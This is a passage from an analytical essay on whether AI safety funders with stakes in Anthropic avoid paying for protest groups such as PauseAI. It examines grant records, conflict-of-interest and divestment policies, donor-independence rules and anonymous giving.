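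A stake in Anthropic therefore doesn't stop a funder from paying for protest. It may still make a grant less likely, but the record is weak evidence of whether it does, because few funders have faced the choice and the sums are tiny.

### Who has paid for protest

| Funder | Stake in AI companies | Known money for protest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures | Moskovitz and Tuna owned Anthropic shares from 2021 and moved them to a nonprofit in early 2025 | None |
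| Jaan Tallinn, partly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Anthropic shares since 2021 | $138,900 in 2023; advance grants to PauseAI US in 2024, amounts unpublished |
| Future of Life Institute | Invests much as Tallinn does, according to him; probably no large direct holding | $200,000 to PauseAI US, published in May 2026 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | None known, but takes money from Tallinn | Not established |
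| Longview Philanthropy | None known, but takes money from Tallinn | Not established |
| Donors on Manifund | Unknown | $100,000 to PauseAI US in late 2024, including $90,000 from one person |

Even the funders that have paid for protest spend very little on it. Tallinn's $138,900 was about 0.65 percent of the $21.3 million in that round. The same share of Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood would be about $240,000, which is most of a year's budget for PauseAI US. In its entry for PauseAI US, the Future of Life Institute describes the grant as support for public awareness and community engagement and doesn't mention protest.

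Tallinn is the most informative case because he has a stake and has paid anyway. He leaves most of the choosing to others. Each of the fund's "recommenders" estimates how much good every extra dollar would do at each organisation that has applied. A computer program then allocates the money in turns, following each recommender's estimates. Tallinn decides how much to trust each recommender and can adjust the final amounts. The fund designed this process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about, which ought to help a group that divides opinion.

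PauseAI US got nothing in the main round of 2024, even though it had already received several advance payments, known as speculation grants, that made it eligible for support from all twelve recommenders. One recommender, Scott Alexander, had once illustrated the odd closeness of AI safety and AI companies by imagining environmentalists and oil firms at the same parties. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $19 million in recommended grants, none of them to a protest group. Either no recommender supported PauseAI US strongly enough or Tallinn's adjustments removed it, and the published totals don't show which.

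The next round is harder to explain by loyalty to Anthropic. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommends $34.3 million in grants without naming a PauseAI group. Yet two of the six main-track recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want AI development to stop, and they were giving away somebody else's money. If people with those opinions passed over PauseAI, an honest grantmaker at Open Philanthropy could easily have done so too. But a list of grants doesn't show who applied, and perhaps neither PauseAI group did that year.

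Tallinn's record has other gaps, as he has said that about half of his philanthropy doesn't appear on the fund's website. In late 2024 Elmore wrote that PauseAI US had no big funders, but about a year later she counted both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute among its supporters. She complained only about Open Philanthropy, which she said had given her "the runaround". The fund's own column shows $0 for PauseAI in 2023, but only because a parallel programme, Lightspeed Grants, had already given it Tallinn's money and the fund didn't want to pay twice.

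Lightspeed and the fund used different recommenders, which may be why the pause campaigns did better in 2023 than afterwards. Tallinn owned Anthropic shares the whole time, so ownership alone can't explain the change. The fund's recommendation for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants the whole industry to stop, rose from $54,000 in 2024 to $1.6 million in 2025. That increase makes it unlikely that he cut off protesters to protect his investment, even if his shares became far more valuable over those years.

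The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) planned to spend $10 million to $20 million on the main track of its 2026 round and to announce the results in September. PauseAI said in a fundraising appeal that summer that its money would run out in October, so it doesn't seem to have been counting on a large grant.

The Future of Life Institute may be a second funder with a stake, since Tallinn has said that its investment policy resembles his own. Its *2025 Audited Financial Statements* show $45.2 million in contributions, $152,000 in interest and no investment gains. It ended that year with net assets of only $4.3 million, so it is unlikely to have a large holding in AI companies unless the accounts carry old private shares at the price it paid for them. Its donors and related organisations could still own AI shares. The Institute gave charities $26.7 million in 2025, so $200,000 is less than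 one percent of a typical year's grants for it too.

The Long-Term Future Fund looks like a natural source of money for a young protest group, but it isn't an independent check on the other funders. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) report in *May 2023 to March 2024* that it paid $5.4 million to 141 grantees over eleven months, an average of about $38,000. It accepted roughly a fifth of applications. Programmes belonging to Tallinn, an Anthropic investor, recommended about $760,000 for it in 2023, and his fund recommended $522,000 for Longview in 2024. Both funders were therefore partly spending his money.

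Funders also react to one another's grants. Someone involved in an AI safety project said that Open Philanthropy had cut a planned grant by $200,000 after the project received that amount from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. An Open Philanthropy employee didn't recognise the case but agreed that a funder shouldn't fully offset other people's money after agreeing to a grant. The absence of a grant can therefore mean that another funder had already given money. That explanation doesn't fit PauseAI well, because it has been short of money for most of its existence.

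Few donors without a large fund behind them contributed, either. PauseAI US's Manifund account shows twelve gifts in its 2024 appeal, totaling exactly $100,000. One person gave $90,000 of that as a single Bitcoin, and complained that the big funders were still concentrating on technical safety work. The other eleven gifts totaled $10,000. PauseAI did well in a vote among Effective Altruism Forum readers on where to send a pot of donations, but narrowly missed winning any. Voting is free, so votes are weaker evidence than gifts of how much people value a group.

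The comparison across funders is evidence against a strong version of the critics' claim, that anyone with Anthropic shares refuses to fund protest. It is almost no help in judging a weaker version, that a stake makes a funder somewhat less willing, because Coefficient Giving also differs from Tallinn in its size, its staff and its main donor's sensitivity to embarrassment. Any of these differences could explain why only one of them paid.

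### Campaigns for hens and housing

Open Philanthropy has funded confrontational campaigns outside AI. In 2016 it granted $1 million each to The Humane League and Mercy For Animals for cage-free egg campaigns. Groups like these demonstrate outside a food company's premises and buy advertisements attacking it until it promises to stop buying eggs from caged hens. PauseAI US uses some of the same tactics against Anthropic, though it has far less money and is demanding much more.

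Open Philanthropy has also supported binding laws. It was a major supporter of Proposition 12, the ballot measure behind California's strict farm animal welfare law, and helped pay for the law's defence in court. Its review of 2023 listed the US Supreme Court's decision to uphold the law among the year's successes. This record makes it hard to argue that Open Philanthropy objects in principle to pressure on companies, or to laws that an industry strongly opposes.

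But the animal campaigners had a better record than PauseAI. In 2015, before Open Philanthropy made its grants, McDonald's promised to stop using eggs from caged hens in its American restaurants. A reader commenting on the 2023 review cited an estimate that chicken campaigns affect about 41 years of chicken life per dollar. Open Philanthropy thought additional money would achieve about a fifth of that average, or roughly 8 years per dollar. These figures are disputable, but nobody can make a comparable estimate for PauseAI, because no government has agreed to the treaty it proposes.

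The demands also differ. A food company can give in by itself, and campaigners can then move on to the next one, but the treaty PauseAI wants needs several rival governments to agree. Years of protest could therefore bring the treaty closer without producing any success that a grantmaker could count.

PauseAI was also smaller and younger. The Humane League and Mercy For Animals were established charities with professional campaigners by 2016, while PauseAI was a few months old when Elmore approached Open Philanthropy. PauseAI's list of its achievements includes more than 2,000 members in its online chat group, more than 100 volunteers and over 40 media appearances. That is a respectable start for volunteers, but it isn't the kind of result the animal groups could show.

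Open Philanthropy's housing grants make size and track record weaker excuses for not funding protest against AI companies. Since 2015, when the YIMBY ("yes in my backyard") movement was very new, Open Philanthropy has been the largest national funder of its campaign for more homebuilding. YIMBY groups later helped to win housing reforms in California and Washington state, but Open Philanthropy couldn't have known they would when it started funding the movement. It was evidently willing to fund an unproven grassroots campaign for changes in the law.

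YIMBY campaigners, though, mostly lobby legislators and speak at planning meetings, so they are less confrontational than PauseAI. Their opponents are local homeowners and councils, and a national donor can tolerate their anger more easily than a public fight with a famous company. PauseAI was both confrontational and unproven, while the hen campaigns were confrontational but proven and the housing movement was unproven but fairly polite.

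The earlier worked example assumed, using an invented figure, that only 30 percent of honest funders would pay for confrontation elsewhere, so evidence that a funder had done so doubled the odds of bias. The real campaigns suggest a higher percentage, because an honest funder had good reason to back the hen campaigns and still doubt PauseAI. If 50 percent of honest funders and 60 percent of biased ones would have paid for such campaigns, the odds of bias rise by a factor of only 1.2.

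The comparison is stronger evidence against the idea that Open Philanthropy dislikes confrontation as such. It also slightly weakens the argument from embarrassment, because angry crowds outside a restaurant chain can embarrass a donor too. But most of that evidence dates from before Good Ventures became more cautious. Different staff also choose the animal grants, so a grantmaker who works on AI policy may never have had to decide whether to fund a protest.

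### OpenAI and Anthropic as targets

A funder protecting Anthropic should be more willing to support criticism of OpenAI than of Anthropic. The PauseAI groups protest against both companies, so grants to other critics are a better test of this, and those grants do not clearly favour Anthropic.

In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1,146,000 for the Center for AI Safety and $1,621,000 for its lobbying arm. Together they received about 15 percent of the round, more than any other organisation. Two years later the Center led the open letter against Anthropic, one of the harshest public attacks on the company. Moskovitz's side had also funded the Center, so two of Anthropic's earliest investors were major backers of the group that led the letter.

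They weren't paying for that letter, as their money came earlier. Their next grants would be more revealing, since a funder loyal to Anthropic might now let its support lapse. Even a lapse would be ambiguous in Tallinn's case, because his fund's recommendations for the Center and its lobbying arm had already fallen to about $1.1 million in 2025, long before the letter.

Tallinn also funds people who check up on AI companies. His fund recommended $31,000 in 2024 for The Midas Project, a watchdog best known for its work on OpenAI. In 2025 it recommended $371,000 for AI Lab Watch, which assesses the safety practices of the leading companies, including Anthropic. It recommended another $251,000 for OAISIS, which supports whistleblowers at AI companies. An investor who wanted only OpenAI to be criticized would presumably have given more to The Midas Project than to AI Lab Watch.

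At least one Coefficient Giving grantee has embarrassed Anthropic's political allies. *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, published by Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, criticises Public First Action for hiding the names of donors other than Anthropic, which gave it $20 million. The article points out that a rival campaign committee backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, discloses all of its donors. This is the opposite of what one would expect if Coefficient Giving wanted its grantees to go easy on Anthropic's side.

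However, none of these critics was asking Anthropic to stop. Habryka claimed that Open Philanthropy would tolerate mixed criticism of Anthropic but would treat a call for it to shut down as bad judgment. A report on political donations does not test that claim, and Tallinn's support for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tests it only for Tallinn. Nobody has identified a recent grant from Coefficient Giving to a group whose main message is that Anthropic should stop building more powerful models.

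Counting attacks on the two companies wouldn't settle the matter either. OpenAI's 2023 boardroom crisis and its long dispute with campaigners over restructuring gave honest critics more to write about for much of this period, so one would expect fair-minded grantees, as well as timid ones, to criticize OpenAI more.

### After the shares moved

Almost two years after Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit, Coefficient Giving still has no known grant to a protest group. It has had the opportunity to make one, because PauseAI appealed publicly for money in 2026.

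If the couple's private stake in Anthropic had been the obstacle, giving it up should have made a grant more likely. The lack of any change is slight evidence against greed as an explanation. It is weaker evidence against loyalty, because Moskovitz could still want Anthropic to succeed after giving up his shares. If Bass is right that the shares went to Good Ventures, the transfer may even have strengthened the tie to Anthropic.

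Other funders' decisions don't provide a useful baseline for these two years, because one more grant and one fewer don't show a trend. The Future of Life Institute published its grant to PauseAI US in May 2026, while Tallinn's fund listed nothing for either group in 2025.

Muehlhauser left Anthropic's board in 2024, which allows another before-and-after comparison, but Open Philanthropy was changing at the same time. Berger wrote in the 2023 review that Tuna and Moskovitz had become more involved, and that some decisions staff had recently made on their own would now reflect the couple's views. The donors' ties therefore began to matter more around the time Muehlhauser's ended. If he had wanted to fund a pause campaign in late 2024, he would have had to persuade a donor who was paying closer attention than before.

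In an older series of grants, Open Philanthropy gave the Future of Life Institute $100,000 in 2017, $250,000 in 2018, $100,000 in 2019 and $176,000 in 2020, the latest grant listed. In 2021 Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Institute cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The Institute called for a pause in 2023. Buterin's gift left it with little need for grants of the size Open Philanthropy had been making, so the timing doesn't establish, as a critic could claim, that Open Philanthropy dropped an awkward ally once it had shares to protect.

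### The Center for AI Policy

Open Philanthropy also turned down the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for binding AI safety laws but didn't protest. This rejection therefore helps distinguish opposition to protest from opposition to anything that would restrain the companies.

Tallinn did support the Center. His fund recommended $288,000 for it in 2024, more than the $204,000 it recommended for METR. The main panel recommended $185,000 of this, and a smaller panel concerned with freedom recommended $64,000. The other $39,000 came from a simulated recommender that averages everyone's estimates. The Center therefore had at least some support from more than one person.

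Despite one good round, the Center was close to shutting by 2025, and the fund's list for that year doesn't include it. Someone who worked in government relations and had met the Center's director praised the team as strong and experienced. Another reader, responding to the suggestion that bad press had scared off donors, thought it would be a great pity if they had given way over one or two unfriendly articles. This reader also thought that lobbyists who gain access by keeping quiet are ignored when they finally say what they mean.

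The critics' theory predicts this outcome, but a funder could also have found the Center's work weak, feared more bad press or preferred another group with the same goals. Several such groups did receive funding. Tallinn's fund recommended $516,000 in 2025 for Encode, which campaigns for AI safety laws, and $1.6 million for the AI Policy Institute, which polls voters and argues for regulation. Open Philanthropy itself had supported the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm also promotes AI legislation. So even funders who had invested in Anthropic supported groups that wanted binding rules.

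The Center's troubles make dislike of protest seem a less important explanation. But they make bias only slightly more likely, because the same funder was paying other people to work on AI policy in Washington.

### The essay's predictions so far

The essay that compared AI safety funding to Moloch made three predictions for the five years from spring 2026. Its author expected that money from Anthropic shares would provide more than 40 percent of the funding for AI safety nonprofits, that groups recommending binding limits on AI companies would grow more slowly than the field, and that METR would grow more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic. The author would accept being wrong if most of the field's money came from outside the industry and the field's work led to binding limits on Anthropic.

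Whether the 40 percent prediction comes true depends on what counts as Anthropic money. Very little of the employees' money has arrived yet. But suppose, with invented figures, that Good Ventures supplies 60 percent of the field's funding and Anthropic shares make up 70 percent of its portfolio. Anthropic shares would then already account for 42 percent of the field's funding (0.6 × 0.7), without any employee donations. The author was thinking about employees, so anyone checking the prediction in 2031 should count the two sources separately.

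Tallinn's fund provides some early figures for the other two predictions. The figures cover only one funder, and its 2024 and 2025 rounds came before the essay, so they are a baseline for judging what happens once the employees start giving.

| Organisation | Recommended in 2024 | Recommended in 2025 | 2025 as a multiple of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $54,000 | $1,607,000 | 30 |
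| AI Policy Institute | $142,000 | $1,635,000 | 12 |
| Encode | $50,000 | $516,000 | 10 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $1,621,000 | $772,000 | 0.5 |
| Center for AI Policy | $288,000 | None | 0 |
| METR | $204,000 | $548,000 | 2.7 |
| Whole round | $19.0 million | $34.3 million | 1.8 |

The first five organisations in the table all want binding limits of some kind. Their combined total rose from $2.16 million to $4.53 million, or 2.1 times as much, slightly outpacing the whole round. The AI Policy Institute does a lot of polling, so its inclusion is debatable. Without it, the later total is only 1.4 times the earlier one, which is slower growth than the whole round's. Because this one choice reverses the result, people who want to test the essay in 2031 would be wise to agree now on which groups to count.

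METR's recommended funding grew faster than the round as a whole. The essay predicts the opposite, although its author didn't expect much change before the employees' money arrived. Some of the growth was conditional, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund would pay $428,000 of METR's $548,000 and $1,392,000 of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's money only if other donors gave matching amounts. These figures are recommendations from one fund, not the organisations' budgets.

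Campaign donations are the best early evidence of what Anthropic's employees want to support. Public First Action funds three committees that spend on elections, and these must name their direct donors. Transformer counted six direct donors in early 2026, including Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and Peter Lofgren, another researcher there. The committees received at least $5.5 million more through Public First Action, from donors it doesn't name. That money couldn't have come from Anthropic's own $20 million, because the company had barred its use in federal elections.

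Pho and Waldron (2026) found in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* that employees and executives at Anthropic gave to the same side. That fits the essay's claim that people who share an employer, friends and a financial interest will give in similar ways. But the biggest donors among OpenAI's staff supported that side too. They gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who wanted states to be free to pass AI safety laws, and to groups that backed him, even though OpenAI's president, Brockman, strongly opposed Bores.

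OpenAI's employees were presumably following their opinions about AI rather than their employer's interests. Anthropic's employees may have been doing the same, but with executives who agreed with them. Their political gifts also show that people who own shares in an AI company will pay for some restrictions on the industry, though supporting candidates who favour safety laws is very different from paying for a campaign to stop the company. No public filing has to name an employee who gave to PauseAI US, so the political records can't show how many have.

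## What recusal, disclosure and new donors can fix

Coefficient Giving has rules on conflicts of interest, Moskovitz and Tuna have given away their Anthropic shares, and METR turns down money from people who work at AI companies. These safeguards deal with different ties, but some of the ties that matter most for protest are not covered by any of them.

### Recusal

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* applies to all "team members" and covers any conflict, real or apparent, between their private interests and their work. Staff who investigate grants must also list financial interests and close relationships that might overlap with their grantmaking, including relatives, romantic partners, close friends, mentors and former employers, and update the list at least once a year. The legal team reviews each list, consults the organisation's leaders and recommends a remedy. The grantmaker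 may only have to disclose the conflict to the people who approve the grant. In other cases, an independent reviewer has to evaluate the grant, or the grantmaker drops out of the investigation altogether (recusal).

Conflict-of-interest rules are best suited to preventing favouritism. The examples in an older version of Open Philanthropy's policy include a staff member whose spouse is an executive at a grantee, and one who investigates a grant to a friend. With PauseAI, the danger is bias against the applicant, because the grantmaker's friend would work for a company that PauseAI wants to stop, such as Anthropic. A catch-all for "any other interests" could cover that friendship, but a grantmaker might not think to disclose it because Anthropic isn't applying for the grant.

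Staff must tell their manager about a conflict when they start to investigate a grant or its renewal. But the funder rarely relies on applications, so a grantmaker who is biased against PauseAI can choose not to investigate a grant to it, and then recusal doesn't come up.

Recusal also requires a suitable replacement. It would have worked fairly well for Muehlhauser's seat on Anthropic's board, since none of his colleagues is known to have had one too. It does much less about friendships that are common across a whole team, because the replacement probably knows the same people. The policy makes some allowance for this by basing the remedy partly on whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available.

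The public summary of the policy doesn't mention the main donors' holdings. It bars staff from trading on inside information or in companies on a restricted list, but it has no equivalent rule for Moskovitz and Tuna, the couple whose money staff recommend spending. Both sit on the board, and it is unclear whether directors count as team members. Even if they do, the legal team would find it awkward to tell the main donor to stay out of a decision, and staff could still guess what the donor wanted.

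A donor can get closer to recusal by letting other people choose the grants, as Tallinn does. Moskovitz did some of this in 2026 by joining Tallinn as a funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, and he is paying for $29.0 million of the $63.1 million in recommended grants, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. He is also helping to pay for Lightcone Commons, a new grant programme that Habryka announced in July. Its evaluators include Habryka and Nate Soares, who wants AI development to stop. A donor determined to protect Anthropic would be unlikely to give these people a say over his money. If they gave any of it to a protest group, that would be the first known case of Moskovitz paying for protest.

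However, a protest group could persuade the fund's evaluators and still not get a grant. Ethan Ashkie, who heads the company that runs the fund's rounds, said in September 2026 that it had not gone ahead with some applications the evaluators recommended that year. The company asked a panel of outside organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. It also doesn't want to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI, and a cautious person might think a picket does that.

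### Giving the shares away

Moskovitz and Tuna no longer stand to profit personally, but the nonprofit that holds their shares still has more to spend when Anthropic does well.

Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, half in one AI company's shares and half in government bonds, and gives away 5 percent of its assets each year, or $500 million. If the shares fall by 80 percent, the foundation is left with $6 billion and its annual grants drop to $300 million. The donors are no poorer personally, but charities receive $200 million less each year and some of the foundation's staff may lose their jobs.

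Suppose a protest group asks this foundation for $300,000, and the staff think its campaign has a one-in-a-thousand chance of bringing about a pause that causes such a fall. The expected loss to the foundation is $4 million (0.001 × $4 billion), about thirteen times the grant. A private investor who refused for that reason would look greedy, but the foundation's staff could sincerely believe they were protecting money for malaria nets. Giving the shares away therefore makes the conflict less selfish but may also make it easier to excuse.

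Selling the shares and buying a wide range of other investments would do more. The foundation in the example has half its assets in the stock, so it loses 40 percent of its assets when the price falls 80 percent. If the stock made up only 5 percent of its assets, the same fall would cost it 4 percent. If Bass is right that Anthropic shares make up most of Good Ventures' portfolio, Good Ventures is more exposed than the foundation in the example.

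Share prices can also rise quickly. Pillai (2026), in *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy*, put Anthropic's pledge of 5 percent of its shares at $48 billion in October. By 23 November the shares in its fund were worth about $74 billion. A similar holding at a foundation would have risen in value by half in a month or so, giving the foundation that much more to lose from a pause.

Coefficient Giving has a stricter rule for new investments. In October 2026 it said that by default it and Good Ventures would keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in, so that their funding of AI policy stays independent of any financial interest. The shares will go to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets and announced the arrangement in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). The foundation says Coefficient Giving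 expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

This commitment comes close to accepting the critics' point that a foundation can have a conflict of interest even when nobody profits personally. But it covers only future equity, not the Anthropic shares that Moskovitz and Tuna gave away in 2025. Applying the same rule to those shares would remove a much larger stake.

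The rule also leaves the funder with a weak, indirect interest in the companies' success, because Coefficient Giving cares how much money there is for malaria. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announces $2 billion for malaria work alone. If the donated shares rose sharply in value, Coefficient Giving could spend some of that $2 billion on something else. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* complains that the two organisations, which it calls the largest in effective altruism, are already exposed to the same volatile source of money. Still, a grantmaker who works on AI policy is less likely to worry about a malaria charity's investments than about their own programme's budget.

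### Refusing money from the industry

Groups that receive grants can protect their independence by turning down some money. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that it was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as the donors weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses all donations made or directed by employees of frontier companies. It has never taken money from the companies themselves, but it does use their free tokens, the units in which they charge for running a model.

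METR's rule does not exclude investors. An Anthropic engineer can't give METR $100, but Tallinn, an Anthropic investor, can support it through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The engineer's gift would threaten METR's judgment less, though METR may reasonably worry more about people it has to deal with at work.

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism has similar rules and turns down anonymous donations of more than $10,000, according to its fundraising page, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*. It has still drawn suspicion. In Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, its director, Cillian Crosson, accused OpenAI of trying to discredit the work of Tarbell's journalists and said that a strict firewall separated the center's funding from their reporting. Critics of a group that takes nothing from AI companies can still object to its other donors.

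Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says it generally asks companies for a market-rate fee to evaluate their models. It refuses payment that depends on the result and takes no other grants from the companies it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company may not take part in evaluating its models. A fee for a defined job gives the company less leverage over Apollo than an open-ended gift would, but Apollo still has a reason to want the next contract.

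Other groups have looser rules. Epoch AI receives funding from large companies such as Google and built a mathematics benchmark with OpenAI. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, does paid consulting under confidentiality agreements that often prevent it from discussing its tests of unreleased models. It promises in *We are committed to transparency* never to sign away its freedom to comment on models that are already public. Transformer found in March 2026 that FAR.AI, the Center for AI Safety and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on gifts from employees of frontier companies. That doesn't necessarily mean they are careless. The institute wants the whole industry to stop, so a gift from an Anthropic employee would be unlikely to keep it quiet.

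Rules like these make an evaluator's verdict on Anthropic easier to trust, but they don't provide money for protest. A group that refuses money under them can become more dependent on the largest funder if nobody else replaces that money. METR has avoided this by finding many donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. A protest group would find some of these donors harder to attract.

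### More donors

In October 2025 Coefficient Giving admitted that too much of the field's money came from it and Good Ventures. It wrote that other funders could "correct our blind spots and make new bets". As an example, it said it had been slow to expand its technical research grants and was glad that a smaller fund had already been paying for some of this work. It also estimated that the projects it recommends to outside donors do two to five times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. One reason is that Good Ventures passes up some outstanding opportunities, though Coefficient Giving did not mention protest groups among them.

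Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety funding seems to be falling. The estimates in the *AI safety funder bulletin* add up to about $566 million for 2025, of which Coefficient Giving gave $409 million, or 72 percent. For 2026 the total is about $1.85 billion, and Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is 54 percent. These percentages are rough because some money is listed under two funders and the $1 billion covers all catastrophic risks.

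Many of the other funders have their own ties to the companies. The OpenAI Foundation, which the bulletin expects to give $250 million in 2026, owns about a quarter of OpenAI. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit that plans to give up to $100 million, used to be the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which bought Anthropic shares alongside Tallinn and Moskovitz in 2021. The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, but it expects to raise about $100 million this year, only about 5 percent of the total. It also concentrates on research and policy in Asia and Europe, so it isn't a likely backer of pickets in San Francisco, despite its independence.

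Many more donors will come from Anthropic's employees, but all of them will have a stake in the same company. Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks.

The number of donors matters less if they all take the same advice. If ten donors each have a 20 percent chance of funding a protest group and decide independently, the chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. If all ten follow one adviser, who has a 20 percent chance of recommending the group, the chance is 20 percent. Real donors fall somewhere between these two cases.

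They may be closer to the second case, given the shortage of advisers that *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes. Coefficient Giving is expanding its own advisory work, and in October 2026 it appointed Joe Huston to lead it. The expansion makes sense because inexperienced donors waste money. But if most of Anthropic's employees follow Coefficient's recommendations, they will add to its influence instead of making up for what it overlooks. A protest group would gain more from a few donors who have their own advisers.

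The new donors would face the same risk. Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimates that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees have about $370 billion for philanthropy, according to TNW. Giving away 10 percent a year would provide about $37 billion. If shares in OpenAI and Anthropic fell by 80 percent, the same rate would provide about $7.4 billion, and all of these donors would have to cut back at once.

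### Anonymous gifts

PauseAI UK accepts money from donors it doesn't name publicly, because much of the funding available to it comes only on that condition. Its leader, Joseph Miller, thinks donors can have good reasons to stay anonymous. Some work at AI companies and fear retaliation from their employers. Others also support political candidates, whom the industry's campaign committees might target, or fund think tanks that don't want to be associated with protesters.

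The group still requires anyone giving more than £1,000 to provide a name, an email address and a country of residence. Above £10,000, donors must also say where the money came from, whether they are acting for someone else and whether they have major financial interests in AI. The board, made up of long-standing PauseAI members, decides whether to accept a donation. A large holding in AI companies doesn't usually rule a donor out, but the gift must come without conditions, and the group will return it if the donor tries to influence its strategy. Recommendations from major donor advisers go through the same process.

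These checks guard against donors who would profit from a protest. An investor in one AI company might pay for pickets outside a rival, or someone betting against AI shares might pay for protests in the hope of pushing the price down. The board can look for such motives, but outsiders have to trust what it reports.

Miller describes other drawbacks of secrecy. It makes wanting a pause look disreputable, when the movement is trying to make it a normal opinion. The group also can't say who hasn't given, because there are so few possible donors that people could identify the actual donors by elimination. That makes it harder to get fundraising advice, because advisers begin by asking whom a group has already approached.

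Anonymous giving could help show why funders refuse to pay for protest. A funder that fears embarrassment, or fears that Anthropic will cut off its grantees, could give in secret, while one that wants Anthropic to win would still refuse. The demand for secrecy among PauseAI UK's donors suggests that fear of exposure is common among people who like the cause. But outsiders wouldn't see secret gifts, so they can't use them to tell which reason applies. For the same reason, a protest group with "no known grant" may have received one.

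### Records that would help outsiders

Coefficient Giving's public database is also incomplete. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, at the start of November it lacked a $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution, announced in July 2026, and a grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research. With a complete list, readers could at least see whom the funder had paid.

Refusals are harder to document. The most useful record would show how far each proposal for protest got, who stopped it and why. Critics could stop blaming the staff if, for example, the staff had recommended PauseAI and Good Ventures had said no. If nobody had investigated a grant, critics could ask why. Publishing any general limits that Good Ventures sets would answer some of these questions without naming applicants, and would save some groups the trouble of applying.

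A recusal log could show how often staff stepped aside because of a tie to Anthropic or OpenAI, and who took over. A register of the main donors' holdings, perhaps in broad ranges, would cover what the staff policy leaves out. There are precedents among charities, such as the Declaration of Interests Register on the website of the Against Malaria Foundation, which is to receive Coefficient Giving's AI shares.

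Publishing these records with names would expose private friendships and romances. Coefficient Giving now encourages staff to disclose too much rather than too little, and they might be less frank with the legal team if they expected the public to read their disclosures. Publishing only totals would protect their privacy better, although in a small team colleagues and grantees could still guess who was meant.

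Publishing the reasons for a rejection can also hurt the applicant. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced that it was withdrawing a recommended grant to John Wentworth because of public statements that it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". Other funders he might have approached could read those reasons too. Even anonymous summaries wouldn't hide much about protest groups, because there are so few that readers could identify each one.

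Coefficient Giving could avoid most of that harm by giving its reasons in writing to groups it has seriously considered and letting them decide whether to publish. Elmore could then have posted the answer she got in 2023 instead of describing it from memory, and readers could have judged whether the reasons were nonsensical. Writing these explanations would take scarce staff time. Grantmakers who expected their letters to appear online would probably also write more blandly and leave out the objections applicants most needed to hear.
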